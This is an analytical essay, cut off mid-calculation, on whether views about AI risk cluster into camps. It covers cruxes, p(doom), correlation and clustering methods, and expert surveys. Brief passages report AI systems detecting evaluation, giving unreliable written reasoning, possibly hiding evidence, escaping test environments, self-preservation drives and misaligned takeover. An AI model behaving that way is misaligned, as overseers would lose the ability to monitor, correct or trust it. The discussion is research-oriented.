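# Do Views on AI Risk Come in Packages? How Beliefs Cluster and What That Says About Their Reliability

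## The questions people disagree on, and what it means for answers to cluster

The debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about when very capable AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, how hard it will be to control, and how well companies and governments will cope. People's answers to these questions tend to cluster. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years often also expects it to improve explosively, to be hard to control, and to catch governments unprepared. Someone who doubts one of these predictions often doubts the rest.

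In this debate, a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. A package is a set of answers to several cruxes that people tend to hold together, and a camp is the people who hold it. How far an outsider should trust a camp depends partly on why its answers go together. The questions may be connected, so that a sensible person who gives one answer will lean towards a particular answer to another, or the members may have picked up the whole set from each other.

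### Four cruxes

A person's timeline is the date by which they expect AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Naam, another skeptic, uses data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comparing forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google figures on how long a task their AI can finish with 80% success. Naam calculates that the AI 2027 scenario had projected tasks more than a hundred times longer.

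Takeoff is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, separates takeoff from timelines by holding the date fixed. Suppose everyone agrees that in mid-2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, the same feedback loop has to wait for physical automation of everything AI depends on, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that many skeptics expect no takeoff at all, and think research would only go modestly faster or avoid slowing down.

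Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to work without bugs for a century or more. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing as each danger does. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when asked about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked another company, he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed enclosures. Yampolskiy is talking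 about controlling superintelligence permanently and LeCun's last remark is about this year's software, so they are not quite answering the same question.

The last question is about institutions. A contributor to *list your ai x risk cruxes*, a forum thread where readers name the questions their view of AI risk depends on, asks whether the world could agree to pause development if the warning were clear enough. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, but they think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their best researchers, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe existing institutions as an important source of stability, though one in need of serious reform. They also expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more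 on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI progresses.

Much of this disagreement rests on technical questions. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner (2025) asks how far the current way of building AI can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether AI systems will remain tools. A confident answer to any of these would change a person's view on at least one crux, and probably on more than one.

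### p(doom)

People often summarize their view of AI risk with a single number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, at 20%. LeCun's figure is effectively zero.

These numbers are less comparable than they look because surveys word the question differently. A large survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used three wordings. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, and the third only those within the next 100 years. Both restrictions exclude some cases, so a consistent person should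 never give a higher probability for a restricted question than for the unrestricted one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the unrestricted wording with an audience at Harvard but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. That could matter a good deal, since someone who trusts governments to step in might give a low number without the word and a high one with it.

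P(doom) is also partly built out of the cruxes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) splits it into four component probabilities. A simpler version with three invented probabilities shows the effect. Say two people both give an 80% chance that AI far beyond human level arrives this century. The first gives a 50% chance that alignment then fails, and a 50% chance that institutions fail to contain the damage. Multiplying the three gives a p(doom) of 20%. The second person gives 10% and 25% for the last two, and ends up at 2%. So it isn't much of a discovery that people who think alignment is hard also report a high p(doom), since this mostly follows from the multiplication.

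### What a correlation coefficient measures

We need a number to say how strongly answers "tend to go together." Suppose we ask a hundred people whether AI that can do nearly all cognitive work will arrive by 2035, and whether alignment is hard.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is manageable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Later than 2035 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

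We can score "by 2035" as 1 and "later" as 0, then "hard" as 1 and "manageable" as 0. The average on each question is 0.5, so every score is 0.5 above or below it. We then multiply each person's two differences from the average. The 68 people who answered "by 2035" and "hard", or "later" and "manageable", get +0.25 because their two differences have the same sign. The other 32 get −0.25. The mean of these products across all 100 people is 0.09.

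The correlation coefficient, r, is that mean divided by the product of the two sets of scores' standard deviations, which measure how widely each set spreads around its average. Here both are 0.5, so r = 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. Dividing puts every pair of questions on the same scale, from −1 (each answer perfectly predicts the opposite of the other) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. If every cell held 25 people, r would be 0, and if everyone were on the main diagonal, it would be 1. The same formula works for answers given as years or percentages.

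The sign of the correlation depends on how timelines are scored. If respondents name a year, a tendency for people with shorter timelines to see more risk shows up as a negative correlation, because earlier years go with higher risk. The correlation of 0.36 is also modest. Someone who knew only a respondent's timeline and had to guess their view on alignment would be right 68 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

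### Correlation, grouping and excess correlation

Suppose the hundred respondents are two camps of fifty. In the worried camp, 80% say "by 2035" and 80% say "hard", and the two answers are independent of each other. That puts 32 people in the top left cell, 8 in each of the mixed cells and 2 in the bottom right. In the relaxed camp, both figures are 20% and the answers are again independent, so 2 people are in the top left cell, 8 in each of the mixed cells and 32 in the bottom right. Adding the camps together gives exactly the table above. The correlation within each camp is zero, so the whole 0.36 comes from the difference between the camps.

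But there need not be any camps. The same table could describe a single population whose views run smoothly from relaxed to worried, with most people somewhere in between. Height and weight are correlated too, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type. A correlation between answers to different questions doesn't show whether people bunch into groups, with relatively few in the gaps.

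Asking more questions helps somewhat to distinguish two camps from a smooth spread of leanings. If the two invented camps answered five questions of the same kind, the expected numbers of people giving zero to five worried answers would be about 16, 21, 13, 13, 21 and 16, with a dip in the middle. A smooth spread with the same correlation between every pair of questions can give nearly equal numbers, about 16 to 18 people at each score. In a small survey, chance could easily hide that difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) inferred two distinct world views among AI experts from a network of correlated statements. That inference calls for care, because statements can cluster even when the people answering them don't fall into distinct groups.

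Excess correlation is correlation between cruxes beyond what careful reasoning would produce. Careful reasoning produces some correlation, called warranted correlation, because an answer to one question is evidence about another or because one thing would cause the other. For example, Cotra notes in a footnote that a person who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect the starting point to come later. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows why. They changed their dates mainly because of a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, from which they infer that AI already makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Anyone who accepts that figure has a reason to expect both that advanced AI will come sooner and that improvement will be rapid once AI does most of the research.

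Excess correlation is the amount by which people's answers correlate more than is warranted. For example, if the links between timelines and alignment difficulty justified a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation in a survey was 0.36, the excess would be roughly 0.16. Excess correlation should be easiest to spot between orthogonal questions, where the direct evidence on one has no bearing on the other. Answers can also correlate less than they should when people fail to notice a connection between the questions.

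Whether people form distinct camps doesn't show whether their answers cluster more than the connections between the questions justify. Two sharply divided camps might have no excess clustering if one disputed fact really does settle most of the questions and the camps disagree about that fact. There might also be a great deal of excess clustering in a population whose views vary smoothly, without camps.

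### Five findings or one

Suppose a camp holds five beliefs that all point towards danger, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If the members based each belief on separate evidence, so that an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 400. An outsider would then have very good reason to think that at least some of the danger is real. Now suppose all five beliefs express a single commitment, which has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all five are wrong is then 30%. The camp states the same beliefs in both cases, and its members may feel equally well supported.

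Dependence also raises the camp's chance of being right about everything to 70%, compared with about 17% for five separate findings. A package isn't wrong just because it rests on a single premise, but outsiders are mistaken if they count it as five findings instead of one.

The same arithmetic applies to optimists. Three of their views could be separate judgements or a single one: LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, the expectation that countermeasures will keep up, and the premise, identified by Koçak and colleagues, that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The AI Futures Project's belief in early dates for advanced AI and its doubts about whether companies can align what they build could likewise be two judgements or one.

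Koçak and colleagues distinguish derivative disagreements, which would disappear if some other disagreement were resolved, from root disagreements, which are independent of the others. In their analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. The method relies on what people say in interviews, which may not reflect how they came to their beliefs.

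People's answers might also cluster because they start from a general picture of what AI is, which is vaguer than a forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and criticizes both utopians and dystopians for tending to treat it as something like a separate species. A person who starts from either picture could answer every crux without looking at much evidence about any of them. A correlation between answers can't by itself show whether people actually do this.

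Researchers could settle the question, or at least narrow it, by working in a particular order. They would first sort the views into camps, so that it is clear whose agreement is in question. Next, they would measure how strongly the answers vary together and check that the result does not come from the wording or from who chose to reply. They would then set a benchmark for how much correlation the questions themselves justify, because without one nobody can tell whether there is any excess to explain. If there is, possible explanations include bias, community, employment and temperament. Combining the camps' opinions into one estimate is safe only after these steps, because it requires deciding how many separate opinions there are.

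## Sorting views into camps: the main typologies

Most of the public argument about AI risk comes from five camps. The first expects catastrophe by default if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The second also expects very fast progress but thinks the right policies could greatly reduce the danger. The third regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades. The fourth wants to speed up AI development, and the fifth thinks the harm AI does today deserves the attention that superintelligence is getting.

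| Camp | Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment difficulty | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by default | No firm date | Deadly at any speed | Far beyond current methods, with only one try | Must stop anyone from building superintelligence |
| Fast progress, reducible risk | Likely within 10 years, with roughly even odds before 2028 | Fast once AI automates AI research | Unsolved, and companies are not on track | Failing now, but an international deal could work |
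| Normal technology | People still do many jobs better for at least 50 years | No fast takeoff, because the outside world sets the pace | Unsolved, but people can keep control without it | Slow and in need of reform, but a main line of defense |
| Acceleration | Soon enough to race for | A decisive advantage for the winner | Developers can handle it | Losing the race is the main danger |
| Present harms first | Rejects the question | Rejects the question | A distraction from what companies do with AI now | Misled by talk of superintelligence |

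### What each camp believes

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that catastrophe is the default outcome. They say current methods give developers too little control over the goals an AI ends up with, so a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites them for the claim that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because nobody can correct a mistake once an AI has taken control. This argument doesn't depend on an early date or a sudden takeoff, since people would still have only one try if superintelligence arrived in 2060 after decades of gradual progress.

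The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is the fullest current statement of the fast-progress view. It says companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, and Lifland and colleagues have since moved towards the early end of that range. They don't expect people to keep control if the race between companies continues. Even if alignment succeeds, they worry that a tiny group might command every superintelligence.

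Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks misalignment is also getting harder to notice. He told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them, that their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that they may soon be good enough at hacking to hide the evidence (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

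The risk is "reducible" in this camp's view because governments could still make a deal. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance. They consider this feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare. Without a deal, the project's outlook is close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. The two groups therefore form one camp if we sort people by what they expect on the current course, but two if we sort them by what they think could still work.

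Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, reject fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the core of their argument as a causal chain. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and then organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and an AI can't remove the later limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, society has many chances to intervene along the way.

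The theory does not require AI progress to stall. Some readers found it more appealing in 2025 because GPT-5, a new OpenAI model, had disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers had probably misunderstood it. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly. On safety, the original essay recommends resilience, the ability to absorb shocks nobody predicted. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

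Supporters of acceleration are harder to place on the four cruxes because some of their most prominent statements are about who should win. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. This assumes a lot about alignment, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligence it can't control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, fits the camp only partly. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that he also told AI companies to own their risks, and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China.

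People who put present harms first often decline to answer the questions. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future. If so, questions about when it will arrive have no answer. Sinha thinks panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rely on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern.

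Rejecting a question is different from answering it with a low number. A survey that requires everyone to name a year will either lose the people who reject the question or record them as believing in very long timelines. To outsiders, rejecting the question can look like a failure to engage. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) makes that complaint about the political left in general.

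### Three ways to build a typology

The table above is a hand-made typology, built by reading what people have published and grouping those who seem to agree. *The Economics of p(doom)* contains another, with "techno-optimists", "AI doomers", and a middle group, often economists, who think both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated. Working from texts keeps people's reasons in view, which is useful because two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% can have quite different arguments for it.

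The disadvantage is that the groups depend on the reader's judgement and on who publishes. Someone who expects enormous growth if alignment succeeds and extinction if it fails fits two of the three groups in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) don't fit comfortably in any row of the five-camp table. In *AI as Social Technology*, they dismiss the idea of a coming superintelligence as a leftover from 1990s science fiction, but they approach AI by way of bureaucracy, which none of the four cruxes is about.

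A typology can look more systematic if it crosses two questions, such as whether advanced AI will come soon and whether alignment is hard, to make four boxes. But the choice of questions determines who counts as similar. Kapoor and colleagues cross belief in AI's transformative potential with attention to the bottlenecks that slow its effects, which puts many AI chief executives in the same box as some of the industry's strongest critics. Many of these people would be far apart on an axis from "speed up" to "slow down".

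Cut-off points also distort the groupings. If the line between "soon" and "late" is 2035, people who predict 2034 and 2036 are put in different camps, while people who predict 2036 and 2070 are put in the same one.

A box can also look empty because the people who hold that view rarely write about it. Those who think that advanced AI is distant and harmless, for example, have little reason to join the debate. Their absence can change how strong a package appears. In the previous section's invented table of a hundred people, 34 expected late AI and manageable alignment. If half of those 34 had never joined the debate, the correlation among everyone else would be 0.20 instead of 0.36.

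The remaining method is statistical clustering, in which a program sorts people by their answers. In k-means, a common version, the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance. The program places that many centers among the data, assigns each person to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes cluster.

This procedure returns clusters even when the data contain none. Suppose a large group of people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, and their answers are spread evenly along the scale, so there are no camps. A researcher asks for two clusters, and the program starts with centers at 10 and 20. The boundary is halfway between them, at 15, and the answers on either side average 7.5 and 57.5. Those averages become the new centers, which moves the boundary to 32.5. Repeating the process moves it to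 about 41, then to about 46, until it settles at 50, with centers at 25 and 75.

The variance within each cluster is now a quarter of the variance in the whole group. The researcher could truthfully report that two clusters account for 75% of the variation in worry, which would sound like strong evidence of two camps. The figure is still 64% with a bell curve, even though the program then divides the group near the middle, where most people are.

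Researchers can guard against this by running the same program on artificial data with a similar spread but no clusters, and seeing whether the real answers divide any more cleanly. They can also draw repeated samples and check whether the same people are grouped together each time. Researchers should run the same kind of test on the two world views that Field inferred from correlated statements.

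The units used for each answer also affect the grouping. If timelines are in years and p(doom) is a fraction between 0 and 1, a ten-year difference in timelines counts for far more than the difference between a p(doom) of 0.1 and one of 0.9. The program will then sort people almost entirely by timeline, and the researcher may conclude that timelines are the main division in the field. Putting both questions on a common scale avoids this, but the researcher still has to judge how much each question should count.

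### Divisions inside the camps

The "AI safety community" is less uniform than the label suggests. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers who were attending. In the online discussion of the results, one commenter objected that the guest list mostly represented a single cluster, which the commenter associated with effective altruism and two shared offices, and which made up perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter listed five clusters that this description doesn't fit well:

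- MIRI
- Pause AI, the campaign to halt development
- academic machine learning
- a loosely defined group concerned with sociopolitical questions and with how many AI systems interact
- the AI company Anthropic, whose cluster the commenter considered more favorable to racing

This is another hand-made typology, by someone who belongs to one of the clusters. The commenter didn't claim a coherent worldview behind the Anthropic cluster. The list mixes organizations, a profession and a research interest, so one person could belong to several clusters. Still, the clusters differ in more than emphasis. Someone who wants to halt development and someone who wants a responsible company to stay ahead may have the same p(doom) but want governments to do opposite things. Even among the survey's 59 published responses, estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%.

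People who want to slow AI down disagree about what the extra time is for. One important question is whether AI capable enough to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. People who think it would be have reason to want a halt lasting decades, while those who don't can favor a plan like *AI 2040*'s, in which companies keep scaling up slowly and in public. Both groups would give the same answer to a survey question about whether alignment has been solved yet.

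Narayanan and Kapoor, the founders of the normal-technology camp, point out a division within it. In their guide, they describe worldviews as tight bundles and warn that mixing theirs with that of "AI 2027" could produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. But they also say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a person can coherently accept one set without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

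Narayanan and Kapoor's second claim about their own view seems closer to the truth. A hospital could take twenty years to reorganize itself around AI while a misaligned system did serious damage somewhere else in the meantime. Someone who believes this accepts the economic half of the package without the safety half, and does so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economic half has resonated particularly strongly, including with people responsible for AI strategy in various industries. Counting all these readers in the camp would overstate how many people share its views on safety.

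"Skeptic" is a poor label for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, but they compare AI to electricity and say that only in Silicon Valley could anyone call their position skeptical. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, rejects their "normal technology" label from a more critical position in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Direct exchanges between camps

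When the camps argue, they don't always agree on what the argument is about. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six theses of the normal-technology essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor, responding in the guide to Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", said he had picked different cruxes from theirs. Self-improving AI is central to Alexander's view, but they had barely mentioned it because they think it would run into the same outside bottlenecks.

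They also talked past each other about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at predicting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of human ability, so a limit on unaided brains isn't evidence against their prediction. A comparison table like the one above can hide this kind of mismatch, because two entries in the same column may be answers to different questions.

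At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They later published eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the joint statement is about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until then, and that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. So they largely agree about the consequences of strong AGI, but disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will have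 to learn from the real world at the real world's pace.

The two teams' disagreement about how much depends on alignment seems to follow largely from their disagreement about how powerful AI will get. Both call alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other kinds of control will help manage the risk. The AI 2027 team agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

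The labels also make the two teams look further apart on policy than they are. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no autonomous AI control of critical systems, and both consider a secret burst of rapid AI improvement dangerous. The title *AI 2027* makes the gap in timelines look wider than it was, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the single year they thought most likely. According to the joint statement, three of them had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 at the time.

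But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on what it implies. Both teams signed the claim that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast roughly that, while *AI 2027* treats it as a minimum that AI will soon far exceed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, an earlier attempt at common ground, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% and someone with a p(doom) of 90% could both sign it.

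In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on prerequisites instead of forecasts. The two they propose are conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and a global security order stable enough for anyone to create those conditions. Many people in several camps could accept both and still disagree about whether a pause would help.

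Some of the agreement between the two teams has probably lapsed. In November 2025, both teams expected that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that something very like it would arrive before 2028. Their policy proposals have also moved beyond the joint list. Before the Senate, Kokotajlo asked for more transparency, which both teams support. He also wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to cut the share of their computing power that goes into AI research and development from about half to around 10%, which the eleven points do not commit Narayanan and Kapoor to supporting.

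## What surveys show about which beliefs go together

A survey can show whether beliefs about AI go together only if the same people answer several questions and the researchers report how the answers relate. Many reports give a separate median for each question, which shows what the typical respondent thinks about timelines and about risk, but not whether people with shorter timelines are also more worried. The few surveys that report how answers relate looked at different pairs of beliefs in very different groups of people.

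### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the nine most common into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

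| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
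| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

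People who thought AIs will be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" perspective is that AIs will have self-preservation drives and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Field shows the two perspectives as a network that links two answers only if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25. The network includes only the five of the nine statements that had the strongest correlations. These choices make the pattern look tidier than the full data would. Two linked answers may share as little as 6% of their variation (0.25 squared). But the links are probably not due to chance. If the statements were unrelated, a sample of this size would produce a correlation that strong in only one or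 two pairs out of a hundred, and nine statements make just 36 pairs.

We would expect answers to some of these statements to correlate because the statements are nearly opposites. This is true of "Catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks," and of the statements about tools without goals and self-preservation drives. Even so, many people didn't fit either perspective. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

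The statement about AI welfare is the exception because, according to Field, it correlated only minimally with the other beliefs. If respondents were endorsing everything their side believes, it would probably have correlated more, since concern for AI welfare is common among people who worry about AI risk. Safety researchers scored about a full point higher on this statement than the other professional groups, although Field describes support as similar in all of them. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from about seven people, too few to have much effect on a correlation across the whole sample.

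Field's "timelines" refer to when respondents want AGI, not when they expect it. The survey's options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. We should expect this difference, because someone who believes AIs can always be turned off has less reason to delay AGI.

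The only statement about dates, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast with a judgement about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and isn't worried could disagree with it, and so could someone who expects AGI in 2080 and is already worried. Field reports that responses to this statement correlated highly with other beliefs, but we can't tell how much of that correlation is due to people's forecasts.

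### Knowing the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Respondents who knew this term better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this term fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar result from a 2023 survey, in which researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it.

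Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it, and a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A skeptic could similarly argue that some concern comes from not knowing machine learning, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with its standard concepts.

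In an experiment in Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that the passages had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, we might expect a larger change, although a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

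### Timelines and risk among safety leaders

The organizers of the February 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees when they expect AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers were between 2031 and 2036. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34% because nine people gave 70% or more.

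People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation between AGI year and risk was weak (−0.25). The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so an AGI date one standard deviation earlier than average goes with a risk estimate only about 6 points higher (0.25 × 24). Most of the variation in the estimates must come from other sources.

One of those sources may be the word "disempowerment". One respondent wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like us were around. Another asked how much control most of us have today over how we spend our time.

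The 2100 deadline probably creates little correlation by itself. A later AGI date leaves less time for a catastrophe before the deadline, but the latest date anyone gave was 2045, which still leaves 55 years. Who attended the summit matters more, because people who see little risk rarely go to such events.

Timelines seemed to make more difference to what people wanted to fund. The organizers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into this problem, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards fewer.

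This doesn't show a split over how likely misalignment is. One respondent called all the problems extremely important and said their answers mostly reflected which ones seemed neglected. Some attendees may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that giving more to one problem meant giving less to another. Takeovers by humans using AI received the highest score of any problem, +0.78.

### Do people disagree about the pace of AI or about its effects?

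*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) looked at a different pair of beliefs. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 401 members of the US public. All were asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

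Respondents then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario. This makes it possible to tell whether their economic forecasts differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how the same AI progress would affect the economy. The economist Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about the AI, not the economics.

The method uses variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that person's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that person's range for the scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates. Karger and colleagues divide the variance of that spread into four parts:

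- uncertainty about effects, because each person gives a range of outcomes within a scenario
- disagreement about effects, because people expect different average outcomes in the same scenario
- uncertainty about pace, because each person is unsure which scenario will happen
- disagreement about pace, because people give the scenarios different probabilities

They illustrate this with two invented forecasters and combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both use a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for growth under rapid progress and 0.6 for growth without it.

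Forecaster A gives rapid progress four times the probability that B does, so A's forecasts make up 80% of the rapid futures. Average growth in those futures is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other futures, where A's share is 40%, average growth by the same method is 2.24%. The gap between the scenarios is therefore 5.36 percentage points.

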